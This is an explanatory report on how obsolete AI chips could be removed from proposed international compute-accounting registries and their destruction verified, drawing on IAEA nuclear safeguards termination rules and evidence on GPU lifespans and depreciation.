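# Retiring obsolete chips from AI compute accounting and verifying their destruction

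## What AI compute accounting is and why chips must be able to leave it

AI compute accounting is a proposed system for keeping a verified record of which chips exist for training and running artificial intelligence models, where they are and who holds them. Several groups of researchers have proposed that states use it as a basis for agreements limiting AI development. It is modelled on the accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps of uranium and plutonium in civilian use so that inspectors notice if some goes missing. The researchers have written a good deal about adding chips to the record but rather little about removing them, though every chip eventually breaks, becomes obsolete or changes hands.

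### Chips, servers and clusters

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor that quickly does the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. It does many thousands of these steps at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. The best-known examples are Nvidia's A100, from 2020, and its H100, from 2022. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of its own fast memory, and a typical server holds eight of them. A cluster is many servers joined by very fast cables so that all their chips can work on one calculation. The largest clusters hold more than 100,000 chips.

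The usual measure of a chip is how many floating-point operations it can do per second (FLOP/s). One floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can include fractions. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a job, such as training a model. A speed in FLOP/s means little without the number format, because a chip can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits, and using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise. The H100 does 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones.

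US export law gets round this with a score called total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the speed by the length of the numbers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the agency that licenses sensitive exports, rewrote the American control on AI chips partly to simplify the calculation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use the same score and give the formula as:

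TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits per number)

The formula multiplies by 2 because each step counts as two operations. For the H100 with 16-bit numbers, the score is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. With 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the score stays about the same.

The H100 is also used as a unit of compute. One H100-equivalent is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or a TPP of 15,824, so an A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100. No single figure fully describes a chip, because memory matters too. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) eased its licensing policy for some sales to China and Macau, but only for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

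### Three proposals and no regime

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them. It may seem odd to count chips when data centres are so much bigger and easier to see. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give several reasons: many small data centres may be able to train a model together, secret ones may be hard to spot, and the chips all come through a narrow supply chain that inspectors could watch. (Scher and Thiergart use "compute accounting" for something else, a log of what each chip has been doing. The sense that matters for retiring chips is the inventory.)

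Three of the proposals together show what such an inventory would contain. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) imagined a treaty under which each state tells an international body the existence, location, technical specification and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and keeps that information up to date. The treaty would allow data-centre-quality chips to be in production facilities, data centres, storage, "elimination facilities" that destroy chips that will not be used again, or in transit between these for a limited time. Baker offered the scheme as evidence that methods used in nuclear inspections could verify such a treaty, and explicitly not as a policy recommendation.

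In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a "guarantee", a second, trusted processor that is attached to the AI chip and can report on what the chip does or limit it. They argue that a registry would still be needed unless nobody could ever tamper with the device, it could block every violation, and chips without it posed no danger. They think it very unlikely that all three conditions would hold at the start. They therefore propose a registry, beginning with a census based on manufacturers' records and any existing government registries, and random visits to check that the registered owner still has the chip. Failed devices would go to a trusted location for destruction.

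The most detailed text is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit whose researchers see superhuman AI as a threat to human survival. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. It would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

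To enforce these limits, the draft requires that any set of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building would exceed this threshold. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. Running at half their top 8-bit speed, they would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so small training runs would be possible outside monitored facilities but forbidden ones would be impractical. Scher and colleagues admit that the threshold would be hard to enforce, because they expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find but clusters below 100 to be difficult. Each party would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, with locations, types, quantities and serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90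 days.

None of this is in force. Scher and colleagues themselves write that the political will does not yet exist. In April, Ansari (2026) judged in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the international proposals were at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. Nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the tools inspectors would need, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

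The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, held talks on AI in 2024. In September 2026 they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). They also agreed on a new dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). In late November they reached an understanding that humans should stay in charge of military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). As of early December 2026, there is still no international agreement that obliges any state to declare its AI chips.

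### The ledger

Whatever form the accounts eventually take, they will rest on the sum that a shopkeeper does at stock-taking:

opening stock + new chips − exits = closing stock

Inspectors can check the closing stock by counting chips at the declared sites, and they can check new chips by monitoring the few factories that make them. Establishing the opening stock is a large problem, but it only has to be solved once. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Exits are hard to check for a different reason, which is that the chips inspectors would want to see are supposed to be gone.

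Suppose a country starts the year with 100,000 chips, buys 20,000 and reports that it has scrapped 10,000. In fact it has scrapped 9,000 and moved the other 1,000, still working, to an undeclared warehouse.

| | On the record | Actually working |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| New chips | +20,000 | +20,000 |
| Exits | −10,000 | −9,000 |
| Closing stock | 110,000 | 111,000 |

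Inspectors who visit every declared site will count 110,000 chips, matching the record. If someone had taken the same 1,000 chips without reporting them as scrap, the record would show 111,000, and inspectors would find 1,000 missing and ask why. The error from a false report also carries into later years, because this year's closing stock is next year's opening stock, and a second false report adds to it. Baker lists this method among the ways of diverting chips ("falsely reporting that chips have been melted") and proposes inspections at the elimination facility to catch it.

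At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100s would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in under twelve days. They would also be hard to find again. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect facilities above ten megawatts, which corresponds to roughly 10,000 H100s. They argue that if every new chip goes into a monitored facility, the search for hidden chips has to happen only once, when the agreement begins. This holds only if chips cannot leave monitored facilities on false papers. Otherwise, the search would have to continue for as long as the agreement lasts.

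### What it costs to have no exits

The simplest defence against false exits from the register is to allow no exits. The Scher draft comes close to this for unwanted hardware by counting a broken, defective or surplus chip as working until the coalition's technical body arranges certification of its destruction. This default seems sensible because it leaves the burden of proof with the owner, but it works only if owners can get the certificate. Otherwise the register keeps growing. An owner who buys 20,000 chips a year and uses each for five years will, after twenty years, have 400,000 chips on the register but only 100,000 in use.

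Aarne and Petrie would not worry much about a long registry, since they expect it to cost little to manage. They favour registering even fairly weak data-centre chips, so that closer oversight is possible later if those chips turn out to be more dangerous than expected. They are surely right about the paperwork, because another database entry costs next to nothing, but inspections cost more.

Inspectors would normally pick entries from the register at random and ask to see the chips. If k of the N entries are false, the chance that n picks miss all of them is about e^(−nk/N), so a 90 per cent chance of catching at least one takes about 2.3 × N/k picks. Baker's estimate follows this pattern. It assumes a deliberately high figure of 2.5 billion chips in the world and that a serious violation needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them, so inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips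 a year.

The work grows in proportion to N, whether or not the extra entries are useful. Finding one of 1,000 false entries among 100,000 takes about 230 picks. Adding 300,000 dead chips to the register raises that to about 920, most of them spent on dead chips. Inspectors could keep the dead chips on a separate list and check it less often, but that list would then be the obvious place to hide a working chip.

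False reports that chips have been retired do further harm if the agreement also limits production. The Scher draft allows a yearly cap on new AI chips, set so that owners can replace ageing ones. Setting this cap properly requires knowing how many old chips are really gone. An owner who falsely reported a chip as retired would keep it and also gain a claim to a new one.

### Four exits

So the accounts need rules for removing chips, as the IAEA has for nuclear material. A chip can leave the accounts through transfer, exemption, release for obsolescence or elimination.

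Transfer moves a working chip from one account to another, so the world total does not change. Under the Scher draft, the technical body would get at least 14 days' notice and would have to approve the move. For a shipment abroad, both countries would also coordinate with the body on routing, custody and receipt. Transfer is the easiest exit to check because every departure should have a matching arrival. If a chip leaves one account and does not appear in another, it is missing.

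Small or low-risk holdings can be conditionally exempted from the accounting, and the exemption can be reversed. In the Scher draft, holdings too small to cross the 16-H100 threshold can stay outside declared facilities provided that nobody pools them, networks them into something bigger, rotates them among sites to defeat monitoring, or uses them for banned training. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards altogether, even though the best are not far behind data-centre chips, on the grounds that large-scale stockpiling would be conspicuous.

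Release for obsolescence removes a working chip from the accounting because it has become too weak to matter. Of the ways out, it is the one that owners of old hardware would most like to have, and the least developed. The Scher draft has no such route for surplus chips, which stay in the accounting until somebody destroys them. Aarne and Petrie recommend that states keep renegotiating their thresholds as technology changes, which could bring old chips back in as easily as let them out. None of the policy categories that Koopmanschap and Barten drew from their eight proposals deals with ageing chips. Scher and colleagues also cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, so a batch of chips that looks harmless when it is released may not be harmless three years later, when nobody knows where it is.

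Elimination means destroying the chip under an agreed procedure that others can check. All three proposals provide for it but mostly leave out the procedure. Baker mentions melting, and Scher and colleagues leave the approved methods to an annex that is not yet written. A destroyed chip cannot be used again, so inspectors who watched its destruction never need to look for it. If a chip is exempted or released instead, they rely on a judgement about what its owner will do next.

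## How nuclear material leaves IAEA safeguards

For more than fifty years, the IAEA has had rules for ending "safeguards", its term for its accounts and inspections, on nuclear material. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out these rules. Known to specialists by its document number, INFCIRC/153, it is a model agreement for states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. The rules are an obvious starting point for retiring chips, but their drafters had a substance in mind rather than a machine, so it is worth checking whether each rule suits chips.

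### Consumed, diluted or irrecoverable

Nuclear material leaves safeguards mainly under paragraph 11, which ends them when the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is unusable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or "has become practicably irrecoverable". Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulation *Termination from IAEA safeguards*, the US government, rather than the material's owner, asks the IAEA to end safeguards, and the Commission then informs the companies concerned.

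Reactors consume uranium by splitting its atoms into lighter elements. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary classes this as "nuclear loss", along with decay in storage, and the operator can write the material off because the atoms are gone. Computing doesn't use up a chip in this way, so hours of use are no reason to take one off a register. An A100 that has trained models for five years does the same arithmetic as on its first day until a part fails, and even then somebody could repair or mislabel it.

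Nuclear accounts record material lost through accident or theft separately, as "other loss". The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (1974), a template for the detailed procedures, also gives a state 72 hours to report a loss above an agreed limit. A chip register would need a separate entry for losses too, to distinguish stolen chips, which still work, from shredded ones.

Dilution works for uranium because getting a few grams back out of a tonne of rubbish takes machinery, chemicals and labour. Selling old chips to thousands of small owners doesn't dilute them in the same way, because each chip stays whole. Suppose a company sells 1,000 H100s as 125 eight-chip servers to 125 different buyers. Each server is below the 16-H100 threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but one determined purchasing agent could buy all 1,000 chips. American nuclear security officials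 call this "roll-up". The U.S. Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order from August, requires sites to consider whether an adversary could gather small lots of material into an amount that calls for stronger protection. Scattered chips can be gathered in the same way, so paragraph 11 gives no grounds for dropping them from the accounts.

"Practicably irrecoverable" fits chips much better, because nobody can rebuild a chip from powder. The word "practicably" also means that inspectors do not have to prove that recovery is impossible. They still have to decide how much effort would make recovery impracticable, which nuclear experts have not found easy.

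### How hard recovery has to be

The IAEA adopted a policy on discarded material in mid-1994, mainly for waste from reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. According to *Termination of international safeguards on nuclear material discards*, an update from the agency's safeguards department, the IAEA must approve the relevant parts of the waste handling up to the point where safeguards end. It must also find that the waste meets criteria on its type, its concentration of nuclear material and its conditioning (conversion to a stable form, such as glass or cement). *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*, by IAEA staff members Fattah and Khlebnikov, had earlier suggested criteria for "measured discards", which are quantities that an operator measures and then disposes of so that they are unfit for further nuclear use.

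The limits are part of an internal IAEA policy. *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits* (Hogue, Moran and colleagues, 2018) describes the reasoning behind them and proposes a way to calculate new ones. The advisers in the 1990s used cost as a proxy for the effort of recovering material from conditioned waste. In 2016, experts convened by the IAEA recommended that recovery from waste should be less attractive than other ways of getting the same material. For plutonium and enriched uranium, they wanted recovery to take ten times as much effort as starting from ore. Euratom, the European nuclear authority, uses a simpler test. Waste stays under safeguards as long as it contains at least 1,000 grams of uranium per tonne, the concentration at which ore comes under them.

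Hogue and colleagues built their formula around that ore:

T = c × W × Σ (k × E × H × V)

T is the highest concentration, in grams per tonne, at which safeguards could end. The sum runs over five steps: opening or pretreating the waste, crushing it, dissolving it, extracting the nuclear material and converting that to an oxide. For each step, E is the effort required, on a scale where ore scores 100, and k is the step's share of the whole job. H adjusts for radiation, and V for the volume to process. W is a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. The constant c is set so that T is 1,000 for ore.

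Waste set in cement differs from ore only in the first step, where cutting away the container takes twice the effort. That step is 5 per cent of the job, so the total effort rises from 100 to 105 and the limit for natural uranium rises from 1,000 to 1,050 grams per tonne. For uranium enriched to 90 per cent, the limit is only 3 grams per tonne, because a bomb needs far less of it. In both cases, a cheat would have to process about 9,500 tonnes of cemented waste to collect one significant quantity. Burnable rubbish is easier to process because incineration shrinks it, so its limit for natural uranium is 350 grams per tonne and a cheat would need 29,000 tonnes. These figures illustrate the method and are not IAEA limits. The effort scores are expert guesses, and the formula does not yet include the tenfold factor.

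By the same comparison, a standard for destroying chips would be strict enough if a government that wanted an undeclared chip would sooner smuggle one, buy one through a front company or make one in secret than recover one from scrap. Unlike ore, these alternatives will not stay equally available, so destruction will have to be more thorough as the rest of the agreement becomes more effective. Anyone can buy an H100 today, so few people would bother to salvage a badly damaged one, but the same chip might be well worth repairing under a treaty that capped production and blocked smuggling.

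The US Department of Energy, which owns the American nuclear weapons plants, also grades its limits by the difficulty of recovery. Its contractors' guide, EFCOG's *Termination of Safeguards Controls Best Business Practices* (2014), ranks material by "attractiveness", from level A, which includes finished weapons, to level E, which needs difficult and complex processing before anyone could use it in one. (EFCOG is the Energy Facility Contractors Group.) Local federal officials can approve termination at level E, while more attractive material needs approval from higher up. The form of the waste determines how much plutonium or uranium-235 it may contain and still count as level E:

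| Form of the material | Limit, per cent by weight |
|---|---|
| Solutions, impure oxides, floor sweepings, slag | 0.1 |
| Filters, oils, graphite scrap, contaminated plastic | 0.2 |
| High-fired incinerator ash, spent resins, salt sludges | 0.5 |
| Waste set in cement, bitumen or polymer | 1.0 |

Material in an attractive form can still qualify for termination if its destination is secure. For example, one set of criteria in the guide covers drums that each contain just under 10 per cent plutonium and up to 200 grams of fissile material, and that are bound for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. Forty such drums could hold a significant quantity. Terminated material also has to stay apart from accountable material, so that nobody can smuggle accountable material out as waste, although a roped-off area may be enough. The August 2026 order from the U.S.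 Department of Energy keeps the five levels but contains no termination criteria.

A similar scale for chips could run from complete servers through bare processors to powder, with stricter approval for forms that are easier to return to use. However, the American system is designed to protect the Department of Energy's own material from thieves. In a chip agreement, the government that holds the chips may be the one cheating, and its own guards would not stop it.

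Reporting can continue after safeguards are terminated. Under the 1994 policy, the IAEA requests notice of any later movement or processing of the waste. States with an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, must report the location or further processing of terminated intermediate- and high-level waste containing plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233. Hogue and colleagues point out that in states with only the basic agreement, nobody reports on terminated material or verifies it again.

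Chips ground to powder would hardly need such follow-up, but chips that leave the register in any better condition would. Chip inspectors have an advantage over nuclear inspectors because a chip, unlike a gram of uranium, can carry a serial number. If a chip recorded as destroyed turns up in a running server, the report of its destruction was false. Inspectors can catch this only if the register keeps its old entries, and the five years for which INFCIRC/153 requires states to keep records may be too short.

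### Transfer to another country

Under paragraph 12, which covers exports, safeguards under the sender's agreement end only when the receiving state has assumed responsibility for the material. In the IAEA's template, the sender gives two weeks' notice before preparing any sizeable shipment, and the shipment then stays on an export account in the sender's name until the IAEA has confirmation from the receiving state. Twice a year, the IAEA sends each state a list of shipments and receipts it could not match.

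Almost all of this would work for chips. The Scher draft already has the same 14-day notice period. The export account is particularly worth copying because it ensures that someone is always accountable for each chip. If a crate goes missing in transit, it still counts against the sender, who therefore has a strong reason to look for it.

Under paragraph 12, the IAEA records new safeguards in the recipient country "where applicable", so transferred material may end up under no safeguards. This matters less when nearly every country has a safeguards agreement. A chip agreement might start with only a few members, and a transfer to a non-member would then remove the chips from accounting altogether. To prevent this, the agreement would have to keep the chips on the sender's account or forbid the transfer.

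### Other uses, leftovers and the military

Uranium has uses outside the nuclear industry, for instance in alloys and ceramics. Paragraphs 13 and 35 allow safeguards on such material to end only if the state and the IAEA agree that it is practicably irrecoverable, and the state must explain why on the application form. If the uranium could still be recovered, the state can get at most an exemption, which the IAEA can reverse.

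Chips would always fail this test, because an owner who uses H100s for weather forecasting or film effects can switch them to AI training by loading different software, perhaps overnight. An owner's promise about how chips will be used could support a conditional exemption at most.

Paragraph 35 also covers residues from which a state does not currently think it practicable or desirable to recover the nuclear material. The state cannot write these off on its own and must consult the IAEA about what safeguards should apply. The accounts list such residues as "retained waste", which comes off the facility's inventory but stays in storage there under safeguards. This category is similar to the separate list of dead chips that would save inspectors a lot of work.

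The nuclear figures are a reason for some caution about that list. When the IAEA checks whether the books balance, it expects an uncertainty of about 0.2 per cent at a uranium enrichment plant and 25 per cent at a separate waste store. Inspectors could count dead chips exactly, so the problem would be working chips hidden among them. A retained-waste category might suit boards waiting for repair or shredding, provided it has a time limit and inspectors test some of the boards.

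Paragraph 14 would be the most awkward to copy. A state can withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military activity that its agreements do not forbid, such as fuelling a submarine. It must declare that it will not use the material for explosives and keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The IAEA agrees to the timing and reporting arrangements, but it does not approve the activity or learn anything classified about it.

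Governments would surely want the same for chips in military data centres. But uranium in a submarine's reactor is not in a bomb, whereas a chip in a secret data centre could be used in a training run that the agreement bans. Paragraph 14 also sets no limit on the quantity of material. A chip agreement with the same clause would depend on the members' good faith about military use, where they are likely to trust one another least.

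### Exempt amounts

Paragraph 36 exempts certain uses and types of material at a state's request, including gram quantities in the sensors of instruments. Paragraph 37 exempts small amounts of anything, up to these totals for the whole country at any one time:

- one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined;
- ten tonnes of natural uranium, together with depleted uranium above 0.5 per cent uranium-235;
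- twenty tonnes of uranium more depleted than that;
- twenty tonnes of thorium.

The one-kilogram exemption limit applies to a weighted sum. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more counts as its weight times its enrichment E, written as a fraction, and less enriched uranium counts as its weight times 5E². The two formulas agree at 20 per cent, but below that the counted weight falls with the square of the enrichment. A state could exempt 80 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent, which contains four kilograms of uranium-235 but counts as one kilogram towards the limit.

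Adding up chips in H100-equivalents also gives a weighted sum, but without the extra discount that low-grade uranium gets. That discount makes sense because low-grade uranium still has to be enriched further. A discount for old chips would need a similar justification, presumably the difficulty of making many slow chips work together.

Under paragraph 38, safeguards must apply again if exempt material is to be processed or stored together with safeguarded material. This rule translates directly to chips, so exempt chips that move into a declared data centre, or join a cluster there, would go back on the register. States with an Additional Protocol must still report the quantities, uses and locations of most exempt material.

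The IAEA learned the value of such reports from its "small quantities protocol", which suspended most of the procedures for states that signed it. States could sign if they had less nuclear material than the paragraph 37 limits and none in a nuclear facility. Under the original version, they did not have to submit an opening inventory or let inspectors in, so the agency could do little to check that the quantities were small. In 2005 the IAEA's board recognised this as a weakness, and the revised version restored both duties. A chip accounting system would repeat the mistake if it exempted small owners without keeping any right to visit them.

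### Closed-down and decommissioned facilities

The IAEA has separate rules for buildings and machines, and in some ways these suit chips better than the rules for material. *Safeguards for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Facilities* describes the usual sequence. After a permanent shutdown, operations have stopped but some nuclear material remains. A facility is "closed down" once the material has gone, although the owner may be preserving the equipment and could restart the facility. The equipment is then removed, and the facility is "decommissioned" only when all the equipment essential to its operation is gone or inoperable.

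A state's safeguards obligations for a facility last until the IAEA has verified that the facility is decommissioned, according to *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle*. *Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities* notes that inspections take less effort as material and essential equipment leave the site. *The Model Protocol Strengthening IAEA* explains that the Additional Protocol still gives inspectors access to facilities that a state has declared decommissioned.

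A data centre that has no chips but still has its power supply, cooling and cables is closed down in this sense. Its owner could install new servers and restart it, so inspectors should keep it on their list. Chips that an owner has switched off and put in a warehouse should also stay on the register, however long they are there, because storage preserves them.

The standard for decommissioning is "inoperable", which is easier to meet than "irrecoverable", and the inspectors' right to return partly makes up for the difference. This arrangement is sensible for machines generally. Applied to chips, it would let an owner disable them without shredding them, as long as the owner kept them where inspectors could check them again. Accepting disabled chips without return visits would be risky, because a chip is far easier to move than a reactor.

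### No exit for obsolescence

Nuclear material does not leave safeguards because something better has replaced it. Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 are meant to detect the diversion of significant quantities of material, and eight kilograms of plutonium is a significant quantity regardless of when it was separated. A newer bomb design does not make it harmless. The closest thing to an exemption for material too weak to matter is in paragraph 36, which covers plutonium that is more than 80 per cent plutonium-238. This plutonium gives off so much heat that it is impractical for weapons. Because the exemption is based on a physical property, it does not have to be reconsidered each time a new product appears.

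American practice comes a little closer to treating obsolescence as a reason to end safeguards. The Department of Energy must first determine that the material has "no programmatic value", meaning that the department has no further use for it. But EFCOG's guide treats this as only one of several conditions, and the material normally also has to be unattractive to an adversary. Similarly, even if a company replaces its A100s because it no longer wants them, someone else might still be able to do harm with them.

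Whether chips should leave accounting once they are obsolete depends on what they are supposed to be too weak to do. If the worry is that a state might secretly overtake the leading AI developers, old chips matter less as the leaders' clusters grow, but they matter more each year if the worry is a model with some fixed, dangerous level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, 1,000 chips could in three years do a job that takes 27,000 of them today. In that case, an old chip is a worse candidate for release than plutonium, which does not become more useful in storage.

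Euratom's ore test suggests a rule that would at least be consistent. An old chip could leave the accounting system if a new chip with the same performance would not have to enter it. Inspectors would then never have to track a ten-year-old processor while shops freely sold new ones that performed just as well. But the rule depends on a sound entry threshold, and if training keeps getting cheaper, that threshold may have to fall even as owners of old chips hope it will rise.

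## How long accelerators stay useful and who buys them used

An owner who wants old chips off the register will probably argue that AI hardware goes out of date within a few years. Whether that is true depends on which lifetime the owner means. A chip's frontier lifespan, which ends when developers stop using it for the largest training runs, is about four years. Its physical life, which ends when it breaks beyond repair, seems to be a good deal longer. Its economic life ends when running it no longer pays, which depends on who owns the chip and what else they could buy.

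### Frontier use

Epoch AI measured each chip design's frontier lifespan as the time from its public release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The researchers found 149 such models, trained on 14 chip designs, and left out consumer graphics cards.

A chip still in use has no final date yet, so Epoch excluded any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months. It chose seven months because 95 per cent of the gaps between successive frontier models trained on the same recent design were no longer than that. This left five designs from Nvidia's V100 (two generations older than the H100) onwards, with a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven earlier designs had a median of 2.6 years, but they are a poor guide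 to the present because developers then used many kinds of chip and trained only about two frontier models on each.

The sample is only five chips, and the dates are slightly imprecise. Epoch knew the hardware behind 64 of 88 frontier models and worked out that 15 of the other 24 could not change the result, which leaves nine that might. Developers also publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, so the measured lifespans are slightly too long. Excluding chips still in use probably has the opposite effect, since the designs used longest are the most likely to be missing.

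For accounting purposes, the bigger problem is that a place in the top ten is relative. A cluster of A100s drops off the list when somebody builds a larger one, but it can still train every model it trained before. When Epoch counted all the notable models in its database instead of the ten largest, a design's last use came 0.3 to 6.5 years after its release. The median was lower, at 2.1 years, because the wider count includes unpopular chips that hardly anyone used for long.

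### Physical survival

A common claim is that the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, including Nvidia's AI chips, last three years at most. It comes from an investor's social media post quoting an unnamed Google architect. Tom's Hardware warned that nobody could verify the architect's name, but found the claim plausible because such chips give off 700 watts or more. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the quotation to what looks like a paid interview with Tegus, which pays insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer technical questions. He suspects that this arrangement encourages people to sound more certain than they are.

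Better evidence comes from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of its operation (one GPU-year is one GPU in service for a year). *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses this study to put the mean life of a GPU at around 2.8 years. But Goedecke points out that in the same study, over 95 per cent of the best-cooled GPUs were still working at three years.

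*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) helps to explain the gap. It covers the 19,319 Titan GPUs installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with a memory error and 1,127 lost contact with their host computer. The other 15,099, or 78 per cent, had no recorded failure of either kind. The GPUs that failed often did so at about three and a half years.

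More than 30,000 GPUs passed through Titan, so the average one spent a little over three years in the machine. But most of them still worked when they left, either because engineers had replaced them early or because the laboratory shut Titan down. A mean life of 2.8 years is close to that average time in service, and also to the age at which the GPUs that failed did so. The figure probably counts removal from the machine as failure, which is like working out how long cars last from the age at which rental companies sell them. Dividing the GPU-years by the recorded failures gives more than 20 years of service per failure, but that overstates life expectancy because few of the GPUs ran for many years.

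Goedecke's figure comes from a survival curve, which handles early removals properly. For each age, the statistician calculates the share of running GPUs that survived, then multiplies these shares together. A GPU removed in working order counts as surviving until that day and is left out of the calculation afterwards. But his figure covers only the bottom third of each cabinet, where the cold air came in. *SSH-Net* (2026), a reanalysis of the Titan data, shows worse survival in the top third. Even at the bottom, survival at six years ranged from above 90 per cent in the coolest positions to just over 60 per cent in the warmest.

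So 95 per cent applies to well-cooled GPUs and is too high for the rest, but it is a much better guide than 2.8 years to how long a chip can work. Titan was also unlucky, because the laboratory had to rework its GPUs three times and both kinds of failure were signs of faulty resistors on the circuit board. GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed in different ways, and too rarely for Min and colleagues to model.

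Today's AI chips draw more power than Titan's and might wear out faster. Epoch AI worked through the figures that Meta published for training Llama 3.1 in 2024, when 16,384 H100s had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days:

16,384 × 54 ÷ 268 ≈ 3,300 days, or about nine years per failure

Another Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), describes a training job on about 32,000 GPUs that stopped unexpectedly 2.3 times a day for every 1,000 servers. Hardware caused 78 per cent of the stops. Faults in the GPUs' memory caused 22.9 per cent of all stops, and faults in their computing circuits caused 7.4 per cent. With eight GPUs to a server, each GPU would cause a stop through one of these two faults about once in thirty years. The rate is this low partly because the engineers had been aggressively removing unreliable GPUs.

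According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. Without repairs, even 2 per cent a month would disable about a fifth of the hardware in a year.

But a restart can often fix a failure. *Leto* (2026), which collects figures from several companies and research groups, reports that ByteDance engineers cleared 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware. It also cites a study of 256 GPUs in which the share was 73 per cent, and a finding that H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s, possibly because they have more memory. A contained memory error can stop the program but leave the GPU usable. An inspector should therefore not accept an owner's failure log as proof that the chips listed in it are dead.

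Old chips have held up fairly well in practice. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s after stress-testing the chips and removing the weak ones. Eight (6.25 per cent) failed in a year of use. At that rate, half would still work after almost eleven years, though the failure rate would presumably rise with age. The French supercomputer Jean Zay runs its GPUs hard for five or six years and then moves them to lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). Goedecke adds that Google has reported eight-year-old chips of its own design at full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Executives have reasons to overstate how long their hardware lasts, but an anonymous quotation is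 hardly stronger evidence.

Breakage alone would therefore clear old chips from a register very slowly, perhaps by 5 or 10 per cent a year.

### Economic life

Companies depreciate servers, which means spreading their cost over the years they expect to use them. A $25,000 chip reduces profits by about $8,300 a year if it is depreciated over three years, but by about $4,200 a year over six. Amazon lengthened its schedule from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025). theCUBE Research notes that Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have since moved to six years, and expects the schedule for AI chips to settle at about five because Nvidia now releases new models so quickly.

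Sceptics think that even five years is too long. The investor Michael Burry estimated that big technology companies would understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). In the same article, the research firm Alpine Macro argued in reply that new software can make an A100 two or three times as fast as it was at launch. It added that demand is growing for inference, the running of finished models to answer users, which often doesn't need the latest chips.

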